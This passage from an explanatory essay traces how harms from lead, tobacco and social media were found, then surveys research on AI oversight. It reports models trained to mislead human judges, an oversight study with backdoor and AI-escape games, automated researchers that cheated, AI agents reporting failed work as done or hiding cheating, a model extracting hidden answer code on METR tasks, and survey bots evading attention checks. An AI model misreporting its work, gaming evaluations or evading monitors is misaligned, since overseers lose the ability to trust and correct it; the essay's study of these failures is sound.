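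In 2022 Michael McFarland, Matthew Hauer and Aaron Reuben estimated how many IQ points Americans had lost to childhood lead exposure. They took children's blood lead levels from national surveys that began in 1976, and estimated earlier levels from how much leaded gasoline Americans burned each year since 1940. They sorted each year's births into seven exposure ranges, used existing studies to estimate the IQ loss for each range, and added up the losses of everyone alive in 2015. The total was 824 million points, or about 2.6 per person. *Childhood Lead‐Exposure Prevention Through Predictive Mapping of At‐Risk Housing Nationwide* attributes this loss to leaded gasoline, but the children also took in lead from paint, pipes and food cans. The estimates for years before 1976 are also less certain than such an exact total implies.

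The harm first went unnoticed because a loss of 2.6 IQ points is nearly invisible in one child, and virtually every child had raised lead levels, so parents had no lead-free children to compare theirs with. Kehoe's control of the research then slowed efforts to link the harm to leaded gasoline, and the industry had the power to delay a remedy until carmakers also needed unleaded gasoline.

### The evidence on social media

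By about 2010, most American teenagers who went online were using social media. In 2017 the psychologist Jean Twenge warned that smartphones and social media might explain why depression had become much more common among teenagers since 2012. Researchers have since run the kind of studies that nobody ran on lead for forty years. The results suggest that social media has real but fairly small effects, at least in adults.

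Facebook opened to one group of colleges after another between 2004 and 2006, so Luca Braghieri, Ro'ee Levy and Alexey Makarin could compare students at colleges that had it with students at colleges that did not yet. Its arrival worsened an index of mental health by 0.085 standard deviations, roughly a fifth of the effect of losing a job. Other researchers have paid people to stop using Facebook or Instagram. In a 2018 experiment, four weeks without Facebook raised reported well-being by 0.09 standard deviations. A much larger experiment before the 2020 election found improvements of 0.06 standard deviations after six weeks without Facebook and 0.04 after six weeks without Instagram.

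Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski are more skeptical. In 2019 they analyzed surveys of more than 350,000 teenagers in thousands of defensible ways, to avoid picking the most striking result. Digital technology explained at most 0.4 percent of the variation in well-being, a correlation of about 0.06. The psychologist Candice Odgers adds that the cause may run the other way, with troubled teenagers spending more time online. *Planned Social Media Ban and Depression and Anxiety in Adolescents* (Bilston, Brown and colleagues, 2026) notes that reviews of earlier reviews have found only small associations. *The Kids Are All Right Online*, a skeptical essay from Thinkable Review, points out that young Australians have reported much less distress since 2022, though they use social media as much as before.

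Small effects can matter when nearly everyone is exposed. Suppose 5 percent of teenagers are distressed enough to need treatment, and social media shifts the whole distribution of distress up by 0.1 standard deviations. If distress is normally distributed, the share needing treatment would rise to about 6.1 percent, which is some 280,000 more people in a population of 25 million teenagers. Researchers don't yet know whether anything like this has happened. The experiments studied adults, mostly for a few weeks, and the college study covered a version of Facebook with no recommended videos.

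The experiments may also miss effects on whole groups. A girl who leaves Instagram while her friends stay on it loses touch with them, so her experience is weak evidence of what would happen if they all left. Comparing users with non-users is also hard because there are so few non-users, just as Doll and Hill had trouble finding non-smokers. A survey for the Australian government found that 96 percent of children aged 10 to 15 used social media, according to *Legislation on young people's social media use requires evidence-based decisions* (2026).

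Companies hold some of the most relevant evidence. In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee, gave reporters internal research in which staff had written that Instagram made body image issues worse for one in three teenage girls. The company replied that this referred to girls who already had such issues. The girls' own opinions also can't establish the cause. Court filings unsealed in 2025 describe a company experiment in which people who gave up Facebook for a week reported less depression and loneliness. The plaintiffs say that Meta, Facebook's parent company, suppressed the result. Meta says it ended the project because the method was flawed.

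### Verdicts and age limits in 2026

In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google's YouTube negligent and awarded $6 million to a 20-year-old woman who had used their services since childhood. Her lawyers had to show only that the companies' negligence was a "substantial factor" in her problems, not that social media caused them (Hindustan Times, *Jury finds Meta and Google liable in social media addiction trial*). Meta responded that teenage mental health "cannot be linked to a single app" (quoted in KIOS, *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial*, 2026). Both companies have appealed.

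In August Meta agreed to settlements with nearly every US state, worth up to $18 billion over ten years, and to limits on how teenagers use its apps. Cyprus Mail's *Social media giants face thousands of US lawsuits* (2026) reports that $5 billion of this depends on its rivals reaching similar deals. The second Los Angeles trial of this kind began in October, but Meta settled that week, according to The Korea Times' *Meta settles with teen in social media depression trial* (2026), and Snap, the last defendant, settled soon afterward. These settlements show that the companies face real pressure to change, but they are weaker evidence that the apps cause harm, since a company may settle to avoid publicity or the risk of a larger award.

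Governments have also acted before the science was settled. Since December 10, 2025, Australia has required the main platforms to take reasonable steps to keep people under 16 from holding accounts. Turkey began barring new accounts for children under 15 in November 2026, and Greece will ban social media for the same age group from January 2027, although France's Constitutional Council struck down a similar law in August (LB.ua's *Італія планує обмежити доступ підлітків до соцмереж* (2026)). The European Commission proposed common rules in September.

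The early Australian results are poor. Xinhua's *Australia's social media ban for under-16s shows limited early impact* (2026) describes a study of 408 adolescents in which more than 85 percent of those under 16 still used a restricted platform three months after the law took effect, some through fake accounts or those of friends and family. Three months is a short time to change a habit, but a government survey reported by 정 and 신 in *12세 소녀 죽음 부른 SNS 막으면 끝?* suggests a problem that may last. The share of children aged 10 to 15 with an account fell from 52.4 to 42.1 percent, while the share using social media fell only from 85.9 to 81.5 percent. Among parents whose children used social media, the share who didn't know they used it rose from 23.3 to 33.3 percent.

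The law targets accounts, so the number of accounts fell by more than twice as much as use did. Use is only a proxy for distress, which may have other causes. The Australian parliament is already working on a further fix, a bill that would make platforms protect children from features such as endless scrolling. Bilston and colleagues are tracking teenagers' mental health under the existing law, but nobody can say whether the law has helped until results from such studies are available.

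The evidence that tobacco and leaded gasoline were harmful came before the power to act on it. Governments have already acted on social media, although it is less clear that social media causes the harms attributed to it. If the skeptics are right, governments are addressing the wrong cause and leaving the real one untreated.

### Harms missing from the sample

The harms of smoking and lead both came to light, and people raised the alarm about social media fairly early. But cigarettes and lead are in the table because someone discovered what they did, so these cases don't support the optimist, even though they seem to. Let s be the share of hidden harms that eventually surface. Every harm on a list of known harms has surfaced, whether s is 0.9 or 0.1. We therefore can't estimate s from the list, even if we add asbestos and a dozen other examples.

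A fairer test would start with exposures. Researchers could list everything that most Americans ate, breathed or used daily in 1950, choose fifty items at random, and study each one thoroughly with modern methods. The share of the harms found that people already knew about would be a rough estimate of s. This estimate would probably be too high, because modern methods also miss some harms.

Ecologists estimate the size of a fish population from the overlap between two catches, and the same method can estimate how many harms remain undiscovered. Suppose scientists have identified 20 hidden harms, courts have identified 15, and 10 are on both lists. The courts found half of the scientists' 20, so if the two worked independently, the courts presumably found half of all harms, which makes 30 in total. The two lists contain 25 different harms, leaving about 5 undiscovered. But a harm that is hard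 for scientists to detect is usually also hard for lawyers to prove, so the lists overlap more than independent lists would, and the estimate is too low.

The harm from leaded gasoline nearly lasted much longer. Patterson noticed the lead contamination while trying to date the Earth, and unleaded gasoline first became broadly available because of an effort to reduce smog. If some known harms were found by luck, others probably remain undiscovered. Optimists can reply that Needleman got his result without Patterson's work on ice or rocks, so this harm could have been discovered in more than one way.

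Tobacco and lead may also be unusually easy cases. The damage appeared slowly, but doctors could count deaths and measure lead in blood, and everyone agreed that cancer and lower intelligence were bad. Part I of Christiano's essay is mostly about goods with no such test, such as whether voters understand the choices in front of them. Distress among teenagers falls between the two, and years of experiments and surveys haven't settled how social media affects it.

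### Whether the lags are shrinking

The time from mass exposure to a binding correction fell from 51 years for tobacco and 39 for lead to 15 for social media. Some of this improvement is probably real, because researchers can now run an experiment on thousands of people in weeks, lawsuits can force companies to hand over their research, and governments copy each other faster. Algeria stopped selling leaded gasoline for cars 47 years after Americans could widely buy unleaded. By contrast, by July 2026, seven months after Australia's law took effect, more than 20 countries had restricted children's use of social media or were considering it, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Growing list of countries move to ban social media for children*.

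But lags would appear to shrink even if harms still took just as long to surface. Suppose a third of hidden harms take 10 years to surface, a third take 30 and a third take 50. By 2026, all the harms that began in 1920 would have surfaced, with an average lag of 30 years. Of the harms that began in 1990, only those with lags of 10 or 30 years would have surfaced, for an average of 20. For harms that began in 2010, the average would be 10, because the slower ones would still be hidden. No one could tell whether the true average had fallen until the slower harms had had time to surface.

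The social media figure also differs from the other two because it measures how fast governments responded to an alarm, and nobody yet knows how much of that alarm was justified. With AI the response may come faster still. The bill that passed Australia's lower house in October 2026, less than four years after ChatGPT's release, also covers chatbots that encourage children to depend on them emotionally. Four years is very fast compared with tobacco, but in Christiano's 2021 story AI transforms the world beyond recognition in three years.

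## Whether AI checking keeps up with AI optimization

The harm from leaded gasoline went unmeasured for decades, but AI researchers can test for hidden errors in weeks. They can train a model to win its judges' approval, compare the judges' verdicts with the right answers, and see whether help from AI makes the verdicts more accurate. Such experiments need tasks with known answers, so they provide only indirect evidence about goods that nobody can measure. They still bear on Christiano's fourth premise, that repair will become too hard for human reasoning.

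### Approval without correctness

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) tested whether RLHF makes a model more correct or only more convincing. In one task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote short programs. Human judges had three minutes to assess each answer, with access to the story, or ten minutes to assess each program. Wen and colleagues checked the answers against those of readers who had no time limit, and checked the programs with a thorough set of tests.

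| Task and training signal | Rise in approval (points) | Judges' error rate before | Judges' error rate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model built for the task | 6.0 | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Questions, general reward model | 9.4 | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 14.3 | 31.3% | 45.7% |

Approval rose in all three setups, while correctness barely changed. In the first, judges accepted 41.0 percent of the model's wrong answers before training and 65.1 percent after. The trained model invented or cherry-picked supporting evidence, and some of its faulty programs passed every test the judges wrote.

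Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll meant to build on this experiment but found serious bugs, which they describe in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'* (ICLR Blogposts). The code cut the stories so short that the model could not have worked out the answer to 86 to 88 percent of the questions, and the reward model never saw the story at all. A model trained this way can learn only to sound right, and in their rerun it gave the same letter about 98 percent of the time. After they supplied the full stories, switched to a newer model and made some smaller changes, accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent during training. They reran only one of the three setups this way and didn't repeat the part with human judges.

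Wen's team replies in *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* that many companies may also have to cut long texts, and that real judges have no time to check a long document. This reply defends the limits on the judges better than the limits on the model. The figures in the table are therefore a poor guide to ordinary RLHF, in which the model can usually find the answer. They may be a better guide to cases where neither the model nor the reward model can determine the truth, which are the cases that worry people who expect drift.

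*Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports a similar pattern. After RLHF, more than 80 percent of a model's answers got the top satisfaction rating, an increase of 48 percent. On one set of tasks, all four kinds of misleading language the researchers tracked also became more common. On political questions, weasel words rose by about 9.8 percent and empty rhetoric by 6.1 percent. Some of the extra satisfaction may have been deserved, so these figures don't show that the answers were worse overall.

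### When the overseer is weaker

Human judges might do better with an AI system to do the checking, but the most capable system may be the one that needs checking. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, studied how often a weaker overseer succeeds. They used Elo ratings, which come from chess. If a player's opponent has a rating D points higher, the player's chance of winning is

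p = 1 / (1 + 10^(D/400)).

At a gap of 400 points, the weaker player wins about one game in eleven.

Engels and colleagues had language models play four games. In debate, the overseer is the judge. In the backdoor game, the overseer looks for a hidden flaw that its opponent has put into a program. In Mafia, villagers try to identify a killer among them. In the escape game, one model plays an AI trying to escape from a company and another plays the company's monitor. For a gap of 400 points in general ability, they estimate that oversight succeeds 51.7 percent of the time in debate, 13.5 percent in Mafia, 10.0 percent in the backdoor game and 9.4 percent in the escape game. The debate figure is close to chance, since a judge who tossed a coin would be right half the time.

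These estimates already assume the best use of a chain, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks one that is stronger still. Every check has to succeed. If equally able players have even chances, splitting a gap of 400 points into two steps of 200 lowers the chance of success from 9 percent to 6 percent, because each step succeeds only 24 percent of the time. If the game instead favors the overseer by 400 points, the same split raises the chance of success from 50 percent to 58 percent, because each step succeeds 76 percent of the time. Using each generation of AI to check the next therefore requires tasks on which checking is much easier than cheating.

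Some of the results favor the optimist. In three of the four games, the overseer gained more from general ability than its opponent did. The exception was the backdoor game, where stronger attackers did better mainly because more of their backdoors worked, rather than because they hid them better. The games are simple. Engels and colleagues told the models to misbehave, and a model that can describe an escape may be unable to carry one out. They measured general ability with ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the answer they prefer, so the ratings themselves measure approval.

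They also warn that the risk of failure grows with repetition. If each round of oversight has a 5 percent chance of failing, the chance that all 14 rounds succeed is slightly under half. This matters most for irreversible failures, such as losing the means of correction.

### Human judges with AI advisers

Some studies test whether AI help brings human judges closer to the truth. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports 507 human judgments on ten scientific and technological subjects that few people know well, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. Each judge chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. By design, about half the judges began with a mistaken belief about the subject.

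Debate raised the judges' accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 percent. With a single adviser, who was told to argue for either a right or a wrong answer, accuracy did not improve (51.3 percent before, 48.8 percent after). When several people judged the same debate by weighted vote, accuracy rose from 45.8 to 65.3 percent. The gains from debate are real, but they took judges from below the 50 percent expected of a coin toss to only moderately above it.

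Weaker AI judges benefited less consistently from debate. It improved GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9 to 90.4 percent in one test, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3 to 78.9 percent, though that drop could be chance. Adding more AI judges didn't significantly help. These results are a problem for efforts to automate the checking, which aim to reduce the need for slow and expensive human review.

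*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) found that debate beat a single adviser by 10 percent overall on disputed claims about COVID-19. Judges with mainstream beliefs improved by 15.2 percent, but skeptical judges, who had more to correct, improved by only 4.7 percent.

The AI systems people consult in practice are mostly right, unlike an adviser who is wrong half the time. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) gave 192 people questions on which GPT-4 was right 75 percent of the time, and told them it was usually but not always correct. Half of them also read GPT-4's arguments for both answers before questioning it. These arguments helped when GPT-4 was wrong but brought no overall advantage. In a second study, people who researched GPT-4's answers online became more confident in them, including the wrong ones. Recchia and colleagues also reexamined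 an earlier experiment with more hopeful results, and concluded that people had probably done well partly because they knew things the model didn't, an advantage that shrinks as models improve.

A little arithmetic shows why checking gets harder as the system gets better. Suppose each question has two possible answers. The system is right a share a of the time, and a checker overturns a share c of its wrong answers and a share f of its right ones. The gain in accuracy from checking is

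c(1 − a) − f·a.

If a system is right 75 percent of the time, a checker who catches 40 percent of its errors and wrongly overturns 10 percent of its right answers raises accuracy by 2.5 points. If the system improves to 95 percent and the checker stays the same, checking lowers accuracy by 7.5 points. People would then do better to accept every answer the system gives, including the 5 percent that are wrong. The checker could instead pass doubtful cases to an expert, so that a false alarm would only take up the expert's time. This would work as long as there are experts who can tell whether the answers are right.

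AI help works better when the reviewer knows exactly what to look for. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) concerns court cases that a plaintiff can win because the defendant never responds. Reviewers checked each case against a list of requirements. With an AI assistant, they were faster and more accurate than without it, and more accurate than the assistant alone. They sometimes trusted it too much, but still caught most of its mistakes.

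Carro and colleagues did not train their debaters to persuade the judges, so their results don't show how well people would resist a system trained to persuade them. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) studies using debate to produce training rewards, as its title suggests. Carro and colleagues review other work on such training, including an experiment in which it reduced reward hacking, where a model exploits flaws in its reward. In another experiment, debate training improved mathematical reasoning, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge.

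### Automating the repairs

The most encouraging result for the optimist comes from using AI systems to fix the failings of language models. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) tested this on ten known failings, including deception, sycophancy (going along with a user's mistaken belief) and giving in to jailbreaks (requests worded to get around a model's safety training). For each failing, five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read earlier research, proposed training methods and tried them on a small model, with about 30 minutes of training per attempt.

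Each method's score came from three to five benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. For each one, Chen and colleagues calculated how much of the room for improvement the method had used:

closed = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score).

Raising a score from 0.5 to 0.8 closes 0.6 of the gap. The overall score was the geometric mean of these fractions across the benchmarks. A method that closes 0.6 of the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third has an ordinary average of 0.4 but a geometric mean of 0, much as in the product column of the three-good example.

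They also hid one benchmark per failing from the automated researchers. For all ten failings, the leading method beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark. The methods they selected for further testing also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large, and almost always reduced the failing in simulated conversations with an auditing tool called Petri. Results from optimizing a single benchmark did not carry over. These results support the optimist's claim that using several varied measures, with one kept back as a check, can make gaming much harder.

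Chen and colleagues compared these methods with ideas from 28 people who had worked in AI safety for an average of 2.5 years and had up to eight hours each. On all seven failings for which people submitted ideas, the best automated method won, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. They acknowledge that the comparison is uneven because the people could not test and revise their ideas. The automated result was also the best of roughly 150 noisy scores. Still, the automated researchers cost about $4 an hour, against $150 for a person, so they could be much less efficient and still cost less overall.

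The automated researchers sometimes cheated. The monitors flagged 39 of 1,601 methods. In 26 of these, a researcher had resubmitted the same method to try for a higher score by luck. Others copied the format of a benchmark or tried to mislead the reviewer, but none of the cheating methods became a reported result. The monitors were also Claude Opus 4.8, so they may share some of the researchers' blind spots.

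In another test, Claude Sonnet 5 tried to fix ten failings in an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours, that version scored 65 percent for alignment on the Petri audit, compared with 72 percent for the version Anthropic released. A somewhat weaker system had repaired a stronger one, as Shulman hoped when he wrote about using fairly aligned AI to make better-aligned AI. The audit covered the same ten failings.

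Both sides of the argument about drift would predict success on these ten failings. Christiano's first premise is that trial and error works for goals people can measure over short periods, and Chen and colleagues chose failings that people can already measure, with tests that take minutes. Someone who expects drift can accept every figure and say that such failings will now get fixed faster than ever. The experiment would be stronger evidence against drift if models trained this way also improved on failings that nobody had named or tested for.

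Chen and colleagues make much the same point about the limits of their work. The automated researchers can't work on a failing that has no benchmark, and observing one that appears only after days of work would take many long trials. They worry that alignment may therefore improve more slowly than capability, for which feedback is easier to get. This worry is close to Christiano's second premise.

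Aleksandr Bowkis and colleagues argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) that important parts of alignment research are hard to judge in this way. Even if automated researchers aren't trying to sabotage anything, their work could look convincing but contain errors that neither people nor AI systems notice. Developers can hold back a new system if they discover it is misaligned, but they would have no reason to if they wrongly believed it was aligned.

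### Work that looks better than it is

In April 2026, Ryan Greenblatt, who studies AI risk at Redwood Research, wrote in *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* that AI systems seem to be getting better at making their work look good faster than they are getting better at doing it. He had mostly used Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. In one case, he asked an AI to set up new computers with an existing script. The script reported errors, but the AI told him the task was done. When he asked about it later, it acknowledged that the script had failed.

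In another case, several AI agents worked separately on improving a number, and he asked another AI to combine their approaches. One approach cheated, which made its results look much better. The AI combining them didn't mention this, and he wasted time having it refine the result. When he finally asked, it told him immediately.

Greenblatt's experience with AI reviewers bears most on the correction loop. Separate reviewers assessed simple work reasonably well. On harder tasks, a worker's write-up sometimes convinced them that the worker had succeeded when it hadn't, and they missed much more cheating when he didn't tell them what kind to look for. They also seemed to judge a project somewhat less well when the agents working on it had run their own reviews along the way. He suspects that work optimized to pass one kind of review also becomes more likely to pass others. Fixes he designed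 for particular problems largely solved one and about half-solved another.

His evidence is personal experience, and he says his usage is unusual because he often gives AI systems very difficult tasks and leaves them to work alone for long periods. He expects this to make such problems more common than in ordinary programming. He can't always tell whether a system was misrepresenting its work or just didn't understand the task. He doesn't think the systems were deliberately sabotaging anything, and suspects that training rewarded work that looked finished. Without a count of successes and failures across a fair sample of tasks, nobody can say how much faster the work's appearance is improving than its quality, or whether later models have the same problem.

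Greenblatt also estimated about a 70 percent chance that the behavior he described would be greatly reduced within a year, or at least no longer be among the main obstacles to using AI. He put the chance that it would virtually disappear at about 45 percent. Both estimates are for tasks as hard for future systems as his were for current ones. But he thought similar behavior would very likely persist on tasks that are very hard to check, where experts often disagree and checking an answer is not much easier than producing it.

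That is a small-scale version of the argument for drift. If by April 2027 the problem has faded on hard-to-check tasks as well as easier ones, the pessimist will lose a good piece of evidence. If it has faded only where people can easily check the work, that would fit the pessimist's account, though someone would still need a trustworthy way to judge the hard-to-check work.

### Three readings for one model

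Even easily checked tasks can stop giving reliable measurements. METR, an organization that tests AI systems, uses more than 100 programming tasks to estimate the length of task a model can complete half the time. It measures length by how long a skilled person would take. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than it had with any other public model in the same setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden code that described the expected answer.

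| Treatment of cheating | Estimated task length (hours) | 95% interval (hours) |
|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure (the usual rule) | 11.3 | 5 to 40 |
| Left out | 71 | 13 to 11,400 |
| Counts as success | over 270 | not given |

METR's highest figure is about 24 times its lowest. Under the usual rule, GPT-5.6 Sol is roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. Under the most generous rule, it can do work that would take a person nearly seven weeks. Counting every cheat as a failure may underrate the model, since it might have solved some of those tasks honestly. But excluding the cheating attempts leaves METR with no data for several of the longest and most informative tasks. METR didn't consider any of the three figures robust, so it relied on other benchmark scores and the general trend to conclude that the model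 was not far ahead of its rivals.

In 2026, OpenAI's audits also found many faulty tasks in coding benchmarks, and the research institute Epoch AI corrected FrontierMath, its collection of very difficult mathematics problems. If a tenth of a benchmark's tasks reject correct answers, an honest, perfect model would score 90 percent. A model that scored 97 percent would look better, but it could have reached that score only by giving answers that the tests wrongly accept, perhaps because it had seen them in training.

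People found these measurement failures, so they also count as successes for the correction loop. The repairs were possible because somebody could solve a mathematics problem again, or read a program and see what was wrong with its tests. METR could read what the model had done and recognized that its measurement had failed, but it didn't yet have a better one. A similar audit of whether an AI adviser had left voters better informed would have no answer key to correct.

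The open cheating partly reassured METR. OpenAI had noticed bad behavior inside the company and told METR about it, which suggested that it would probably notice worse behavior too. But METR said it might worry more if later models showed far fewer faults, because they might have learned to avoid detection. Suppose a model cheats in 10 percent of its runs and monitoring catches 80 percent of the cheating, so the developer sees it in 8 percent of runs. If the developer sees cheating in only 1 percent of runs after more training, the model may be cheating in about 1.3 percent, or it may still be cheating in 10 percent while monitoring catches only a tenth of it. METR says an ordinary test before release can't settle the question, because outsiders would need deep access to the company's internal systems.

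## When AI writes the reports and statistics

METR could tell that GPT-5.6 Sol was cheating because it could read what the model had done. Most people who judge an institution see only documents about its work. A minister judges whether a welfare system treats people fairly by reading a report on it, and city officials judge how their police behave by reading what the police wrote. AI increasingly drafts such documents while also doing more of the work they describe, so the documents may come to have the same faults as the work.

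### Two checks with the same blind spots

Suppose two reviewers check a set of reports, and each misses 10 percent of the faults. If their mistakes are independent, only 1 percent of the faults get past both of them (0.1 × 0.1). If they always miss the same faults, 10 percent get past both, and the second reviewer adds nothing. In general, if each reviewer misses a share m and the correlation between their misses is ρ, the share that gets past both is

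m² + ρ · m(1 − m).

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often language models make the same mistake. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, whereas random choices would have matched a third of the time. More accurate models agreed on their errors more often, even when different companies had built them. Random choice is a weak baseline, because some wrong answers seem plausible to nearly everyone. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found that when nearly all of 37 models agreed on an answer marked wrong, the answer key was sometimes mistaken.

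Newer models still tend to make the same mistakes as each other. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 judge which of two answers was better. Each was right 91 to 93 percent of the time, but they made the same mistakes 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Their errors had a correlation of 0.56. With that value in the formula, two reviewers who each miss 10 percent of faults would together miss 6 percent. A second AI check would still help, but much less than its makers might hope.

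Using more models as judges doesn't help much. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) found that nine models from seven families provided about as much information as two independent judges. When all nine agreed, they were still wrong 9.1 percent of the time, compared with about 0.02 percent for independent judges. Panels of people were roughly twice as independent. But Kohli treated the majority view of 100 people as the right answer, so a mistake that most people make would not count as an error.

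### AI readers and AI writers

AI reviewers may also favor AI writing. Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2024), in *AI-AI Bias*, asked models to recommend one of two products, one described by a person and the other by GPT-4. GPT-4 chose the product it had described almost 90 percent of the time, while human research assistants preferred GPT-4's description 28 percent of the time. With summaries of scientific papers, the assistants also preferred GPT-4's version, so the models' preference there may have been reasonable. The models tested are now old, and the human comparison was small.

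Models show similar preferences in hiring. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (2025) tested models on 2,245 résumés that people had written before generative AI became common. *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models* (Pagan, Ebling and colleagues, 2026) reports that those models preferred their own versions 67 to 82 percent of the time. Pagan and colleagues had eleven models write cover letters for the same candidates and nine of those models score the letters from 1 to 10. Letters by the most favored model scored 0.45 points above average when the judges saw only the letter. When the judges also saw the candidate's CV, the largest advantage for any model was 0.12 points.

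Facts about the candidate evidently reduce the effect of style, which supports the optimistic view, at least while AI isn't also rewriting the CVs. But small advantages still matter when candidates compete. In the worst combination, about 2 of 25 stronger candidates lost to weaker ones because of which model had written their letters.

AI already writes a fair amount of the text that institutions rely on. Weixin Liang and colleagues estimated that by late 2024 AI had written or heavily edited about 18 percent of the text in American consumers' complaints about financial companies, and up to 24 percent in corporate press releases. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) reports that 21 percent of the peer reviews for ICLR 2026, a large AI conference, were written almost entirely by AI, although the conference forbade this. In a sample of reviews, AI gave papers an average score of 4.43,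 compared with 4.13 from people. That gap may partly reflect which papers AI reviewed. All these estimates depend on software that can misidentify AI writing.

AI could strengthen what Hirschman called voice by helping people who find writing difficult explain what went wrong when they complain. But it can also change what they say. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) describes a model that, when asked to improve people's posts on political topics, shifted their average position on every topic tested. If thousands of residents use the same model to write to the city about its police, the city could misjudge what they think.

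### AI answers in online surveys

The political scientist Sean Westwood built an AI system that takes online surveys while posing as a person with a particular age, income and education. It remembers its earlier answers and makes plausible typing errors. It passed 99.8 percent of 6,000 attention checks, which are questions meant to catch bots and careless respondents. When a question told humans to type 17 and AI systems to type digits of pi, it always typed 17. Westwood calculates in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (2025) that 10 to 52 such respondents could have changed which candidate led in national polls of about 1,600 people before the 2024 American election.

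His critics reply that this shows only what AI could do. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, point out that completing a survey is much easier than joining a survey company's panel, building a credible history and taking part repeatedly without detection. Two of them have ties to Prolific, which recruits survey participants. The journal that published Westwood's paper rejected their reply.

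Prolific also funded the most direct evidence. Its software flagged under 1 percent of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies as probably not human, but around 16 percent of 400 responses from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, according to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*. In a trial, the software caught all 125 surveys completed by AI and wrongly flagged none of the 124 completed by people. With only 125 AI surveys tested, it could still miss about 2 percent of similar ones, and it might miss far more from a system designed to evade it. Westwood objects that outsiders can't test the software.

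The flagged answers were mostly poor, more like those of old scripted bots than of chatbots. For now, AI respondents are probably rare in most surveys. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* describes people who trade survey accounts and tips for getting paid, a problem that predates AI.

Real people also use AI to answer survey questions. Westwood cites a 2024 sample in which 34 percent of participants said they had used it for open-ended questions, which an AI interviewer would need people to answer in their own words. Pew Research Center notes that some companies have stopped asking people and instead ask AI what people would think. A city that used such a poll to find out whether residents missed their evening patrols would get an answer based on what people had said elsewhere, before the patrols ended.

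### A review with invented references

In December 2024 the Australian government hired the consulting firm Deloitte to review a computer system that automatically penalizes welfare recipients. The review was meant to be an independent check on automation, and the contract was worth about A$440,000, according to CFO Dive. The government published the report in July 2025. Chris Rudge, who studies health and welfare law at the University of Sydney, noticed that it was full of errors and alerted journalists. The report cited academic papers that didn't exist and contained a made-up quotation from a court judgment, Fortune (2025) reported.

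According to letters that the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations later released, a journalist told the department on August 22 that the legal scholar Lisa Burton Crawford had not written two of the works the report attributed to her. Deloitte apologized for the errors. In early September it told the finance department that AI had probably contributed to them, because its staff had used AI to complete citations and summarize a legal case. The employment department, which had paid for the review, said nobody had told it this and demanded the last instalment of A$97,587 back. In October Deloitte (2025) admitted that it hadn't followed appropriate review procedures.

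The correction loop worked within a few months, but it needed someone who knew the field well enough to be suspicious, and it helped that anyone can look up a book. Deloitte said the errors did not affect its findings, which may well be true, since the AI use it admitted to concerned references and formatting. But to verify a finding about the welfare system, readers would have to examine the system themselves, as the government had paid Deloitte to do.

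### Police reports and medical notes

Axon, which makes police body cameras, sells a tool called Draft One that writes police reports from the cameras' audio. The officer fills in gaps, edits the draft and signs it. Axon's own evidence for the tool was a study in which 24 experts rated reports written with it at least as good as those written without it for completeness, neutrality, objectivity, terminology and coherence, according to Police Magazine. That list does not include accuracy, which experts can't judge just by reading a report, as they can coherence, because they need other evidence of what happened.

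Axon also promised to save officers time. A briefing from the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU, 2024) cites a randomized trial in one department where officers using Draft One wrote their reports no faster. The digital rights group EFF investigated the tool in 2025 and concluded that police chiefs and outside researchers have no meaningful way to audit its use. StateScoop's *AI tool that writes police reports needs better oversight, transparency, report says* explains that nobody can tell which parts of a finished report came from the officer and which from the machine.

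A police report used to be separate evidence from the recording. If an officer wrote from memory that a man had threatened him, and the audio contained the threat, each supported the other. If AI writes the report from the audio, the report will probably agree with the audio even where the audio is misleading, and the officer may then remember the incident as the draft describes it. Agreement between the report and the recording is then very weak evidence of what happened.

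Officers do complain about some errors that slow them down. In an Indiana town, they reported that a simpler Axon product made so many mistakes that a 30-second form took three minutes, according to Techdirt. They would have much less reason to complain about a mistake that made an arrest look better justified.

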